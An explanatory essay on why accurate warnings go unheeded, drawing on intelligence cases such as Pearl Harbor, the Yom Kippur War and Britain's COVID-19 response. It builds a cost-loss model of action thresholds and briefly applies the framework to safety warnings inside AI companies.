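# The warning–response gap: why accurate warnings go unheeded, in intelligence work and at AI companies

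## What a warning is and where the gap opens

The warning–response gap is the failure of decision-makers to take seriously or act on an accurate, timely warning. Scholars of intelligence and conflict prevention have studied the gap for decades, mainly through surprise attacks, wars and mass killings. The same problem now arises at AI companies, where employees report dangers in models that their employers want to release.

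Good information often changes surprisingly little. States pay for large intelligence services to see trouble coming. Sometimes the services do see it and tell the minister or president who could act, but that person carries on much as before.

### Signals, forecasts and warnings

There is no agreed definition of a warning. The Anticipation Hub's *Warnings as Social Processes* records contributors' doubts that anyone needs one, and *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) found that American intelligence officers and scholars use the basic terms in contradictory ways. A warning can usefully be defined as a message telling someone able to act that a specified harm may be coming.

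*Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) uses public records to reconstruct the months before Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. Those months contain examples of signals, forecasts and warnings, which this definition has to distinguish. A signal is a piece of evidence that bears on a possible harm, whether or not anyone notices it. Troop movements in Crimea that winter were signals. A forecast is a judgement of how likely something is, addressed to nobody in particular. A poll of 905 international relations scholars, taken on the eve of the intervention, was a forecast, though a poor one, since only 14 percent thought annexation likely. A warning tells someone who can act about a possible harm. The European Union's delegation in Moscow gave a warning in October 2013, when it told its superiors that Russia might use Crimea to retaliate if Ukraine signed an agreement with the EU.

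Warnings differ in how specific they are. A strategic warning concerns a broad or longer-term threat, without an exact time, place or method. The Polish and Swedish foreign ministers gave this kind of warning when they told their EU colleagues over months that Russia would go further if the EU left Ukraine on its own. A tactical warning concerns a particular event and specifies its time, place or method. The EU's consulate in Sevastopol came close to giving a tactical warning in January and February 2014, when it reported the troop movements and said they pointed to Russian plans for the area.

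Signals should not be counted as warnings, as Meyer and Otto (2016) urge in *How to warn*. After a disaster, anyone can go back through the files, find the signals and call them ignored warnings, which makes the decision-makers look worse than they were. How good the real warnings were is a separate dispute. Turning signals into a warning takes a good deal of work. Woocher (2008), in *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning*, objects to the usual picture of someone ringing an alarm bell. On Woocher's account, analysts first estimate which threats are largest and how soon they may arrive, then study the dangerous cases closely enough to describe how each might unfold, and only then communicate the result to people who could prevent or soften the harm.

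Proctor would retire the words "strategic" and "tactical" because they cause misunderstanding, but they are still useful for showing what kind of response a warning permits. Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School give an example in an essay for KCSI, a centre for intelligence studies at King's College London. Norway's services gave a strategic warning that Russia was interested in acquiring sensitive technology by buying companies. There was no particular sale to stop, so lawmakers gave the government a general power to intervene in activities that put national security at risk. Less than three years later, in March 2021, the government used that power to stop a Russian buyer from acquiring Bergen Engines, whose products the services thought would be of great military value to Moscow.

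### Where the term comes from

The political scientist Alexander George and Jane Holl wrote about the problem in 1996 and 1997 for a Carnegie commission on preventing deadly conflict. Their subject was preventive diplomacy, the attempt to head off a crisis before it turns violent. Specialists in that field disagreed about a great deal, but none doubted that prevention needs early warning, according to the publisher's summary of *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy* (George and Holl, 1997). George and Holl pointed out that policymakers tend not to take early warnings seriously, let alone act on them. Later writers who credit them mostly say "gap" instead of "problem", the word in their title.

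The idea contradicted a common assumption among people who built early-warning systems, that more accurate forecasts would bring quicker prevention. Woocher reports that by 2008 forecasting had improved impressively, but its developers still complained that officials did not use it. They had mostly tried to fix this with better models and better bureaucratic channels, and had paid little attention to how officials make decisions.

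### Hearing, believing, deciding, acting

A warning described as "ignored" may have failed at any of several steps on the receiving end. A decision-maker has to hear and understand the warning, believe it, decide what to do about it, and see that somebody does it. Research on public emergencies identifies similar steps. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) describes how people who receive an alert understand it, believe it, personalize it (conclude that the danger concerns them) and decide what to do, checking with others as they go. These steps take time, which is one reason action lags behind an alert even when nobody is being stubborn.

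The Russian hacking of the Democratic National Committee (DNC), the body that runs the US Democratic Party, shows how much these failures differ. In Ikani's account, American intelligence agencies knew of the intrusion in 2015 and knew who was behind it. That September an FBI agent telephoned the DNC, hoping to brief its cybersecurity team. The DNC had no such team, and the operator put the call through to a general help desk, so nobody heard the warning. In a later call the agent gave the warning to an employee, who doubted that the caller was from the FBI and wrote a short, unalarming memo. The DNC cooperated fully only in June 2016, and the next month WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails. The CIA briefed the White House in August. Officials there were receptive, but a Senate committee later found that they had argued over courses of action without really settling on one.

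A decision can also have no effect. British officials who rehearsed a pandemic in 2016 recorded as one of the lessons that government bodies did not share information properly, and this was still true in 2020.

In *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics*, Meyer (2020) observes that many outside experts and intelligence analysts are content to be "heard and understood" and do not press for anyone to accept their advice or act on it. An analyst with that aim can fully succeed even if the harm still happens. In *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts*, Meyer, De Franco and Otto (2019) instead treat a warning as an attempt to persuade, and try to explain why some warnings win people over and others do not.

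### When doing nothing is a response

According to Grønning and Stenslie, a decision-maker who hears a warning, believes that the harm may come, and decides to leave things as they are has still responded. They write that a warning needs some reaction from the decision-maker to succeed, but that "a conscious and informed decision" against countermeasures is enough. Under Ikani's similar standard, decision-makers have to take a warning seriously and consider it, but may then dismiss it if their reasons are substantive.

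A warning is a claim that a harm *may* come, and acting on it has drawbacks whether or not the harm comes. Before the Yom Kippur War of 1973, Israeli leaders had received warning but were reluctant to mobilize, because a call-up might itself encourage Egypt and Syria to prepare for war and would hurt the Israeli economy. Even if that judgement was disastrous, these were legitimate considerations. Inaction followed by catastrophe therefore does not prove that there was a gap between warning and response. Nor does catastrophe prove that a warning failed, since the warned party may have done what it could. The United States accepted its own intelligence about Russia's coming invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and took countermeasures, but Russia invaded anyway.

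This allowance is open to abuse, because any minister can say afterwards that they weighed the matter carefully. Meyer advises "a healthy dose of scepticism" toward leaders' explanations of why they missed or disbelieved a warning, and wants it to be clear beforehand who is responsible for acting or declining to act. The useful evidence is what the recipient did at the time, including the questions they asked the warner, the options they considered and the reasons they wrote down. Without such evidence, a decision not to act is hard to distinguish from a failure to get round to deciding.

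### Two types of failure

*Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, a book of sixteen recent cases edited by Grønning and Stenslie, divides failures by who failed. According to Proctor's (2025) review, in a Type A failure the intelligence service does not detect the threat and communicate a warning. In a Type B failure the service gives the warning but policymakers do not act on it, and only this type is a warning–response gap.

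Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 belongs to Type A, because the reports stopped inside the intelligence service. The signs were plentiful, including daily drone flights and practice assaults on replicas of Israeli bases. By one account, senior intelligence officers disregarded the reports reaching them because they believed Hamas would avoid provoking a counterattack. Within days of the attack, the head of Israeli military intelligence said that his service had failed to warn. The opening weeks of COVID-19 in the United States belong to the second type. According to Grønning and Stenslie, leaders who distrusted their intelligence services ignored intelligence that a deadly virus was spreading in China and beyond.

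The division is harder to apply in practice than in theory. Proctor's review notes that some of the book's own cases are hard to classify. A warning that gets lost on its way up from the analyst has no obvious category, and neither does one that arrives but is too vague to convince anybody. Whether a vague warning is the warner's failure or the recipient's depends on how far one thinks the duty to warn includes a duty to persuade. Grønning and Stenslie seem to set limits to that duty, while Meyer and colleagues treat persuasion as the whole problem.

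### Ikani's scale, and the United Kingdom before COVID-19

Ikani grades each case on three dimensions, each with five grades, rather than labeling it a success or a failure. The analytical dimension covers whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process dimension covers how the warning moved through the organization to people who could act on it. The political dimension covers how ready decision-makers were to hear the warning and judge it on its substance.

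| Grade | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate judgement of the threat | Effective message to decision-makers | Acceptance, and real consideration of action, with time to avert, soften or deter the harm |
| Near success | Almost complete, minor errors | Small delays, still time to act | Good understanding, some doubt about the best course, workable options |
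| Moderate success/failure | Gaps or partly wrong interpretation | Delay or confusion that narrows the options | Bias or low receptivity, but some action |
| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action, owing to bias, rival interests, unclear responsibility or few options |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No timely and effective message | No understanding, no options or no agreement; late response or none |

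Good marks on one dimension do not make up for bad marks on another. In the DNC case, Ikani rates analysis a full success and process a significant failure. The British case is worse on every dimension.

Ikani grades the British government's analysis a *significant failure* because the warnings of a pandemic were real but prepared the government for the wrong disease. Planners had known for years that a pandemic might come, but they had influenza in mind. The government's 2010 national risk assessment put a major public health catastrophe in its top tier of threats, and the 2018 assessment again ranked a pandemic among the gravest. The 2018 assessment scored the impact of pandemic flu at five out of five and that of newly identified infectious diseases at three. The type of disease mattered in practice because people with flu are contagious for a shorter time, spread it less often without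 symptoms, and can take existing antiviral drugs. After two exercises in 2016, Public Health England reported that the country was not ready for a severe pandemic and relied too heavily on its experience of the 2009 flu.

Ikani grades the process a *complete failure*. Scientists had no structured way to advise ministers, government bodies had no protocols for sharing information, and groupthink formed around the idea of letting the virus spread in a managed way until the population became immune. Ikani grades the political dimension a *significant failure*. Ministers worried about how the public would react to masks and lockdowns, and often gave more weight to the economic damage of a lockdown than to the damage from the virus. This grade is presumably less severe because ministers did eventually act.

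Evidence published since then makes the process grade look too harsh. In a November 2025 statement on the *Module 2 Report*, Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic, called the response "too little, too late" and February 2020 "a lost month". In her account, the warning signs were there once scientists knew that the virus had left China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. All four UK governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch it. Hallett also praises the main scientific advisory group for the quality and speed of its work, but faults the government for not giving it clear objectives. Because this warning reached ministers, communication did not fail completely on Ikani's scale, though the warning may not have been forceful enough. Meyer cites a Reuters investigation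 which found that British scientists had not pressed their fears strongly on the government.

The British failure is better read as two failures. Up to the end of 2019, the main fault lay in warnings that described the wrong disease and preparations that officials knew were inadequate. From February 2020, the governments had a warning about the right disease but were slow to respond. This second failure is the warning–response gap in the strict sense. Hallett gives an estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have meant about 23,000 (48 percent) fewer deaths in England by 1 July 2020.

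### The same roles at an AI company

At an AI company, the safety staff fill the analysts' role. They are the employees whose work includes finding, testing for or reporting dangers from the company's models. The decision-maker is an executive or the board, depending on the company's structure. A worrying test result is a signal, and it becomes a warning when somebody tells an executive who could delay a release what harm the release may do. Many AI companies also publish a safety framework, a set of rules for which dangers to track, how to test for them and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. Governments seldom commit themselves in advance like this. When a company has done so, outsiders can compare its response to a warning with the one it promised.

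## When a warning is good enough to act on

The definition of the warning–response gap assumes that the warning was accurate. This is easy to establish after a disaster, but nobody knows it beforehand, so decision-makers have to judge the warning by other things, such as the evidence behind it and whether anyone can act on it. A warning that turns out to be right may still have been a poor basis for action when it arrived. The more often this happens, the less the recipients are to blame for the gap.

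### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941 is the standard case. American codebreakers could read most messages in Japan's main diplomatic cipher within hours. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter judged that the United States had never before known so much about an enemy. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), she set out to explain why the attack still came as a surprise.

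Wohlstetter's explanation distinguishes signals from noise. A signal is evidence of the attack that is actually coming, and noise is everything else that reaches the same people, including evidence of attacks that never come. Signals about Hawaii competed for attention with signs of a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia, and in Washington also with many reports on the war in Europe. Codebreakers translated 50 to 75 Japanese messages a day. Officers carried the most important ones in locked briefcases to a handful of senior officials, then took them back and burned them. Those officials had no time to study the messages critically, and each assumed that the others had read them the same way, according to L. B. Kirkpatrick's review of the book for the CIA. There had also been three earlier alerts that year, in June, July and October.

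A message that looks like a warning in hindsight may have been weak evidence when it arrived. On 15 November 1941 Tokyo told its consulate in Honolulu to report twice a week on the ships in harbor, and the US Navy decoded the order on 3 December. The order now looks like preparation for the raid on Pearl Harbor. But David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, points out in a 1991 article republished by HistoryNet that Tokyo wanted to know about ships in many places. Between 1 August and 6 December, 59 intercepts about ship movements concerned the Philippines and only 20 concerned Hawaii, while others concerned the Panama Canal, San Francisco, San Diego and Seattle. Evidence supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it would be less likely if the hypothesis were false. Tokyo was also asking about ships in some ports it never attacked, so it might well have sent the Honolulu order even if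 it had not been planning a raid there.

Kahn concludes that Wohlstetter was wrong and that "there were no true signals". Japan never told its diplomats about the plan and never mentioned Pearl Harbor in a radio message to the strike force, and the Americans could read only 10 to 15 percent of each message in the main naval code. His argument is persuasive about codebreaking, but the commanders in Hawaii did have a warning of some kind. On 27 November the navy cautioned them that Japan seemed ready for a "sudden aggressive move in any direction", as Copple (2024) recounts in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*. Naval analysts in Hawaii expected Japan to attack British Malaya. Wohlstetter also concedes that none of the last-minute lists of likely targets included Pearl Harbor, so the two historians disagree less than Kahn suggests. The commanders had an accurate warning of war but no comparable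 warning that it would start in Hawaii.

### The warnings nobody remembers

Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened, affects official inquiries as much as anyone. When Congress reported on Pearl Harbor, its members already knew which papers in the file mattered. Their report suggested that, with more imagination, "someone should have concluded" that the base was a likely target, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

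Hindsight also hides the warnings that were wrong. Richard Betts (1978) repeats a story, in a footnote to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, about a researcher at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year the "worriers and fretters" came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. "I was only wrong twice," he said. He was right in well over nine years in ten, but his forecasts were useless because he missed both world wars. The worriers were right about both wars and wrong in the other years. A historian who starts from 1914 or 1939 will find accurate warnings that the Foreign Office did not heed, but an official in 1911 heard much the same predictions and had little way of knowing that they were wrong that year.

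In January 2019, about a year before the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Director of National Intelligence warned that the country remained vulnerable to a large outbreak of contagious disease. Erik Dahl (2020) notes in *Warnings Unheeded, Again* that the same testimony also warned of growing threats from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and environmental change. A president who read all of it would have known that a pandemic was possible, but would still have had to decide which of these dangers to spend money on first.

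### Betts's argument that failures are inevitable

Betts, a political scientist, argues that no reorganization of intelligence services can prevent strategic failures. The argument rests on several premises, each open to dispute.

Analysts cannot reach certainty, because what they see usually fits more than one explanation. Egyptian troops near the Suez Canal in October 1973 might have been there for their yearly exercise or for an invasion. One reply to the claim that such ambiguity has to end in failure is that decision-makers can manage without certainty. *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, a paper in the journal *Intelligence and National Security*, criticizes methods that try to eliminate uncertainty and recommends that analysts assess it instead. If analysts estimate the chance of an invasion at about one in three, a minister can compare that risk with the cost of preparing.

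Betts next says that judgement is ambivalent. During the Vietnam War the CIA criticized the results of American bombing but occasionally issued more hopeful assessments, one of which the national security adviser brought to the president's attention. Rules for better judgement can fail too. In the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American officials went wrong partly because they followed the latest raw reports over refined analysis. Before the Yom Kippur War, people made the opposite mistake and disregarded raw indicators that contradicted finished analysis. A rule of trusting the finished analysis would have helped in the first case and hurt in the second. This is a good argument against simple rules, but a weaker one against hoping for better evidence, which can sometimes settle a divided judgement.

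The third difficulty is that reforms decay. After the 1973 war, the Agranat Commission, Israel's official inquiry, called for more room for dissent among intelligence analysts. Copple observes that the old habits were back fifty years later. Israeli intelligence had obtained Hamas's attack plan more than a year before October 2023, and officials dismissed it as "totally imaginative". Even reforms that last may not help much. Betts notes that American intelligence already had a counterpart to each change proposed for Israeli intelligence after 1973, yet it also failed to foresee that year's war.

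Others are more hopeful about reform. Kirkpatrick, reviewing Wohlstetter in the 1960s, thought that postwar changes had substantially removed many of the weaknesses she described. That looks complacent after the American failure in 1973. Dahl has better evidence, which suggests that some reforms last for decades. American agencies seem to have shared information well once news of the coronavirus emerged in January 2020, as they had not before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Disease-tracking systems that governments and researchers strengthened after SARS and Ebola were among the first in the West to report the outbreak.

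Betts's last premise, which matters most for the warning–response gap, is that major failures are due mainly to the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. As examples, Copple cites research on the start of the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case American intelligence produced a clear warning, but it did not fit the policies that presidents and defense officials were pursuing. The difficulty with this premise is that leaders also hear incorrect estimates, often from equally senior people, and can't be sure at the time which estimates are correct.

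Betts finds that the usual remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate, planning for the worst case or merging agencies, are impractical or create new problems. If he is right, some failures will always happen, but warning might still be made to work more often. To find out, researchers have to study cases where it did work, and mostly they have not. James Wirtz, writing for the Finnish think tank Centrum Balticum, reports the standard criticism that his field explains failures and ignores successes, which can hide the differences between them.

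### Dahl on specific warnings and receptive leaders

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, compares successes with failures and argues that prevention needs both precise, tactical intelligence and decision-makers who are willing to listen and act. He considers more imagination and better analysis less important. This contradicts the usual reading of Wohlstetter, in which the key facts were already in the files and someone only had to pick them out.

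The clearest comparison is between Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later. Edwin Layton was a naval intelligence officer in the Pacific both times. In December 1941, when Japan's aircraft carriers fell silent on the radio, he assumed they were in home waters. By the following June, codebreakers could read parts of the main naval code. War on the Rocks' *The Battle of Midway* quotes the forecast Layton then gave Admiral Nimitz, the fleet commander. Layton expected the Japanese carriers to strike early on 4 June, approaching from the northwest along a bearing of 325 degrees, and thought the Americans could spot them some 175 miles from Midway at about seven o'clock. Nimitz committed three precious carriers based on this forecast. When the first sightings came in, he told Layton that his forecast was off by five minutes, five degrees and five miles.

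Layton had better material than half a year earlier, though he was not a much better analyst. His superiors were also more receptive, because after Pearl Harbor no American admiral needed persuading that Japan might attack a distant base. Both of Dahl's conditions improved at once, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much each contributed. Two reviewers also read Dahl's account of Pearl Harbor differently. Herman Reinhold, in a review for Air University Press, takes Dahl to be saying that the United States lacked tactical intelligence before the attack. Jamie Sculerati, in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, takes him to mean that the information was there and the commanders were not receptive to it.

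Dahl's terrorism cases show the value of precision. American agencies gave many warnings about al-Qaeda in the spring and summer of 2001, including a briefing for the president titled "Bin Laden Determined to Strike in US". None of them referred to the September 11 plot, which was already under way. In 1993, officials had specific information about a plan to attack New York and stopped it. They were also alert because terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center earlier that year.

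Reinhold finds the book's nine shorter test cases cursory and too American in outlook. He also asks what President Johnson, however receptive, could have done about the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968. Sculerati notes that military commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, but police and prosecutors need a case that will stand up in court and often set ambiguous reports aside. Precise intelligence may therefore matter more in some professions than in others. The theory is also somewhat circular, because Dahl defines receptivity as a willingness to listen to intelligence and act on it. The claim that receptive leaders act on warnings is informative only if a researcher can find signs of receptivity that do not depend on what the leader eventually did.

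### What strategic warning did for Norway

The Bergen Engines case, in which Norway used a general security law to stop a sale to a Russian buyer, suggests that strategic warnings, which are broad and undated, can also help prevent harm. Proctor reviewed sixteen recent cases and found that none contradicted Dahl's view that precise warning is what prevents harm, and that most supported it, but that Bergen showed how effective strategic warning can be.

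According to the Norwegian Ministry of Justice and Public Security's *Government blocks sale of Bergen Engines* (2021), the company's engines and technology would have strengthened Russia's military, yet export controls did not cover them, so an official checking only the list of controlled goods would have had no reason to object. The government instead relied on the 2018 security law to block the sale. That law set a general rule, which lawmakers could write without knowing which company Russia would try to buy, or when.

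Norway still needed a tactical warning to use the law, and it was slow to react when one came. gCaptain's *Norway blocks Bergen Engines sale to Russians* reports that Rolls-Royce, which owned Bergen Engines, had told the authorities late in 2020 about a possible Russian deal, and that opposition parties complained about the delay. The case fits Dahl's theory fairly well. The government acted on a precise warning, using a power it had because of a vague warning years earlier. How specific a warning has to be depends on what the recipient is supposed to do with it.

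### Are the warnings as good as scholars say?

Christoph Meyer, who treats warnings as attempts to persuade, became suspicious of a claim he kept meeting in coverage of disasters, notably the Rwandan genocide, that leaders had disregarded good early warnings. According to King's College London's *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?* (2019), he wondered whether the literature exaggerated the quality of the warnings and underestimated how hard it is for decision-makers to know whom to believe.

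The resulting book, Meyer, De Franco and Otto's *Warning about War* (2019), covers Rwanda in 1994, Darfur in 2003, Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014. For each conflict, it examines how warnings were received by three governments (the American, British and German) and three international organizations (the United Nations, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe). Earlier research had mostly studied warnings from inside government separately from those of outsiders. This study covers both, and follows how analysts, diplomats and senior officials, as well as journalists and staff of non-governmental organizations, tried to persuade recipients over time. It examines whether recipients noticed a warning, accepted it and acted on it.

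The authors found that a few factors shaped what happened to a warning, including the characteristics of the conflict, the political context and the relationship between the source and the recipient. The same message could therefore succeed with one government and fail with another. They concluded that conventional accounts are too quick to blame unreceptive leaders and a lack of "political will". As an explanation, political will has the same weakness as Dahl's receptivity, because the main evidence that leaders lacked it is usually that they did nothing.

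All four conflicts turned violent, so the study offers little evidence about warnings that helped to keep the peace or warnings of wars that were never coming. Its strength is that, within each case, some warnings persuaded people and others did not. This undermines the idea that leaders simply do not listen. It does not excuse any particular leader, and Meyer wants decision-makers to answer for rejecting warnings from trustworthy and authoritative sources.

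### The mistake of waiting for certainty

Copple, a defense researcher, argues that it is a mistake to act only on warnings that leave no room for doubt. She once watched a group of American military planners try to define "unambiguous warning". Everyone disputed everyone else's definition, and after more than 90 minutes they disagreed more than when they began.

Israel's plans in 1973 show the danger. They assumed 48 hours of unmistakable notice, enough to call up the reserves and move them to the border. Israeli intelligence also had an informal checklist, "the Concept", of what Egypt would need before it went to war, including long-range air power and enough Scud missiles. The head of military intelligence therefore watched Egypt's airfields. But Egypt had given up on opening with air strikes and was preparing to cross the Suez Canal on the ground, under cover of its yearly exercise. On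 4 October it let some reservists go home, which seemed to confirm that this was only an exercise. On 5 October Israel's commanders realized what was happening. The partial call-up began the next morning, the day of the attack, at least two days later than planned.

An opponent who knows what you are waiting for can avoid showing it to you. Copple writes that Egypt could delay the call-up by supplying enough contradictory information, without having to hide its army. Waiting for more evidence is risky even without deception, because the threat keeps developing in the meantime. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a decision analysis paper, mathematically models the analyst's choice at each point between alerting the decision-maker and waiting for more signals. The right time to alert depends on how likely the possible scenarios look at that point, how fast the crisis is moving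 and what the decision-maker cares about.

Copple wants military plans that work on ambiguous warning. The risk is that such plans will also mobilize armies for attacks that never come, which is expensive and sometimes provocative. Part of the answer is to start with a small step that can be undone. On 10 March 2021 the Norwegian authorities said that a risk to national security from the sale of Bergen Engines "cannot be ruled out" and that they had to pause the sale to gather facts, according to the ministry's *NSM notifies Rolls-Royce that it is considering blocking the sale* (2021). Eight days later they had enough facts to decide. Not every danger allows such a pause, but where one is possible, the warning does not have to be very strong to justify it.

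### Warnings that make themselves look wrong

Suppose analysts predict an attack, the army mobilizes, and the enemy calls the attack off because it has lost the advantage of surprise. The prediction is now false. Betts takes this paradox from the historian Avi Shlaim, who pointed out that the intelligence service's success would discredit its analysis. Grønning and Stenslie add that the damage to its reputation can make a service more cautious about warning next time.

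The paradox also distorts the record scholars work from. People usually call a warning accurate when the harm it described happened. Heeding a warning makes the harm less likely, so many good warnings that people heeded are never counted as accurate. A collection of warnings that "came true" will therefore contain too many unheeded ones, even if decision-makers respond well most of the time. This explains some of the apparent tendency for accurate warnings to go unheeded.

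A false alarm is a warning of a harm that would not have happened even if nobody had acted. Telling it apart from a successful warning takes evidence about why the harm did not happen. In 2006 British authorities broke up a plot to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives, so the danger was clearly real. The American warnings about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq were false alarms, because the weapons did not exist. Often there is no such evidence. Israel's commanders thought an Egyptian attack more likely in May 1973 than they did that October, and none came in May. We cannot tell from that alone whether they had misread Egypt or Egypt had changed its mind.

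### Four tests for a warning

Because the outcome is such a poor guide, it is better to judge a warning by what its recipient could see when it arrived. Four tests help with this.

*Is it specific enough?* In December 1940 the admiral in charge of naval forces in Hawaii told his superiors that a war with Japan would probably begin with an air strike on Pearl Harbor, but he gave no date. The navy's warning of November 1941, nearly eleven months later, gave an approximate date but did not name Pearl Harbor.

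Whether a warning is timely depends on how long the response takes. Two days would have been enough to mobilize Israel's reserves in 1973, while passing a new law can take years. Wirtz advises strategists to check that their plans do not require weeks of notice when their analysts can provide only days or hours.

*Does it reach someone able to act?* In Proctor's (2024) terms, an explicit warning is given deliberately to people with both the authority and the responsibility to respond. About an hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, two radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The officer on duty assumed the aircraft were American bombers and told the operators to disregard them. Wirtz thinks analysts and officials should decide in advance who will receive a warning, who will recognize it as one and who will act on it.

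*Is there something to do about it?* The warner doesn't need the whole answer, but the recipient should be able to take at least one step, even if it is only to pause and find out more. If there is no such step, as may have been true for Johnson over Czechoslovakia, inaction is weak evidence that the recipient wasn't listening.

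## How decision-makers discount warnings

A warning can be specific, timely, sent to the right person and easy to act on, and still get no response. The decision-maker may discount it, giving it less weight than its content merits because of who sent it, how far off the harm is or who would suffer. Discounting isn't always a mistake, because it can benefit the decision-maker while harming other people.

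### The source, the delay and the victims

Doubting the source of a warning is often sensible. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst warns before 80 percent of real attacks but also on 20 percent of the occasions when no attack is coming. If attacks come on one occasion in twenty, a warning raises the chance of an attack from 5 percent to about 17 percent. A minister who hears the warning and still thinks an attack is unlikely has understood it correctly. Past false alarms can also reasonably lower trust. The minister errs by discounting the warning for reasons unrelated to its accuracy, such as the analyst's rank or politics, or by dismissing it when a phone call would settle the matter.

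Discounting a harm because it is delayed is harder to judge. A government that can earn 5 percent a year on its money should pay at most about 61 million today to avoid a loss of 100 million in ten years, so some discounting is reasonable. It becomes a mistake when people keep putting off a precaution they agree is worth taking, always meaning to start next year. A politician who ignores a flood risk because the flood will probably come after the next election has not miscalculated, even if the decision is bad for the country.

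That politician is really discounting harm that falls on others, in this case a successor and the public. Such a decision-maker can fully believe a warning and still conclude that the harm is mostly someone else's problem. Many people would call that a moral failing, but it involves no error of judgement, so better evidence will not correct it.

### The action threshold

Weather forecasters use the simple cost-loss model for such choices. A fruit grower hears that there may be frost tonight and must decide whether to pay to heat the orchard. Let *C* be the cost of heating, *L* the loss from frost if the grower does nothing, and *p* the probability of frost. Heating seldom saves the whole crop, so let *e* be the share of the loss that it prevents.

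A grower who does nothing expects to lose *pL* on average. A grower who acts pays *C* for certain and still expects to lose *p*(1 − *e*)*L*. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when

*C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*L* < *pL*,

which simplifies to

*p* > *C*/(*eL*).

The right-hand side is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which acting on a warning is worth its cost.

The grower owns the orchard, but a minister or an executive would usually bear only part of the loss. Suppose the decision-maker pays the whole cost of acting and would bear only a share *s* of the loss. Acting then averts a private loss of only *seL*, and the private threshold is

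*p* > *C*/(*seL*).

In an invented example, delaying a project costs 100 million, the possible loss is 2 billion, and a delay would avert half of it. For everyone taken together, the threshold is 100 million divided by 1 billion, or 10 percent. If the decision-maker bears a quarter of the loss, the private threshold is 40 percent. Suppose an accurate warning puts the danger at 20 percent, and the decision-maker believes it. A delay would save 200 million on average, twice what it costs. But the decision-maker's share of that saving is only 50 million, so the project goes ahead even though nobody misjudged anything. If the decision-maker's share of the loss, *s*, were below a tenth, the private threshold would be above 100 percent, and the decision-maker would not pay for the delay even if the disaster were certain.

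Doubts about the source lower *p*, while harm that is delayed or falls on other people raises the threshold *p* has to reach. Stronger evidence helps overcome doubts about the source but may do nothing to lower that threshold.

In the model, decision-makers can also respond too readily. Their threshold depends on their share of the loss relative to their share of the cost. Someone who bears a quarter of each is back at the 10 percent threshold. An official who would be blamed for a disaster but pays nothing for precautions has a threshold near zero, and will want precautions against almost anything. An AI company may instead have too high a threshold, because it bears the cost of a delayed release, which is higher if rivals are close behind, while much of the harm could fall on outsiders.

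This rough model measures every loss in money. It leaves out any special fear of ruin and the option of waiting for more information.

### What voters reward

How much a disaster hurts a politician depends partly on how people vote afterwards. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending with the results of the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties. It separated relief, which the government pays after a disaster, from spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning. The study compared each county with itself over time, so the results do not merely reflect lasting differences between counties. It also controlled for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

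Healy and Malhotra found that raising disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points there, and they estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, even though they estimated that each dollar of it prevented an average of about $15 in later damage. The next project funded might prevent less. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness, much as one would expect if politicians were responding to what wins votes.

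These voters favored relief that went directly to individuals and gave no measurable credit for shared benefits such as clearing debris. "Myopic" is a slightly misleading word for them, because they did not favor spending just before an election over spending a year or two earlier. Whether people can see what they got seems to matter more here than impatience. A president who gets no votes for preventing damage has an *s* close to zero, at least in elections.

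Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters care only about relief. In their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the reverse. Respondents also judged an imaginary governor seeking re-election who either had or had not raised disaster spending through higher taxes and cuts elsewhere. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising it on relief.

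The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The survey told people what the governor had done, whereas real voters seldom hear about a levee that held. People can also tell a pollster they would vote for a prudent governor without having to do it, though there is some evidence that they mean it. Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness proposed by legislatures, and voters had approved nine of them, about the usual rate.

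The warning–response gap depends more on what politicians think voters will reward than on what voters want. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents cared more about relief than prevention. A legislator who neglects flood defences for that reason is following an incentive they have misjudged.

The voting study shows an incentive and spending that fits it, but none of this evidence shows that an official believed a warning and set it aside to win votes. Specialists in conflict prevention often suspect something similar in their own field. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. They attribute the failure to spend that money more to "misaligned incentives and low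 risk tolerance" than to weak evidence, but they do not test this.

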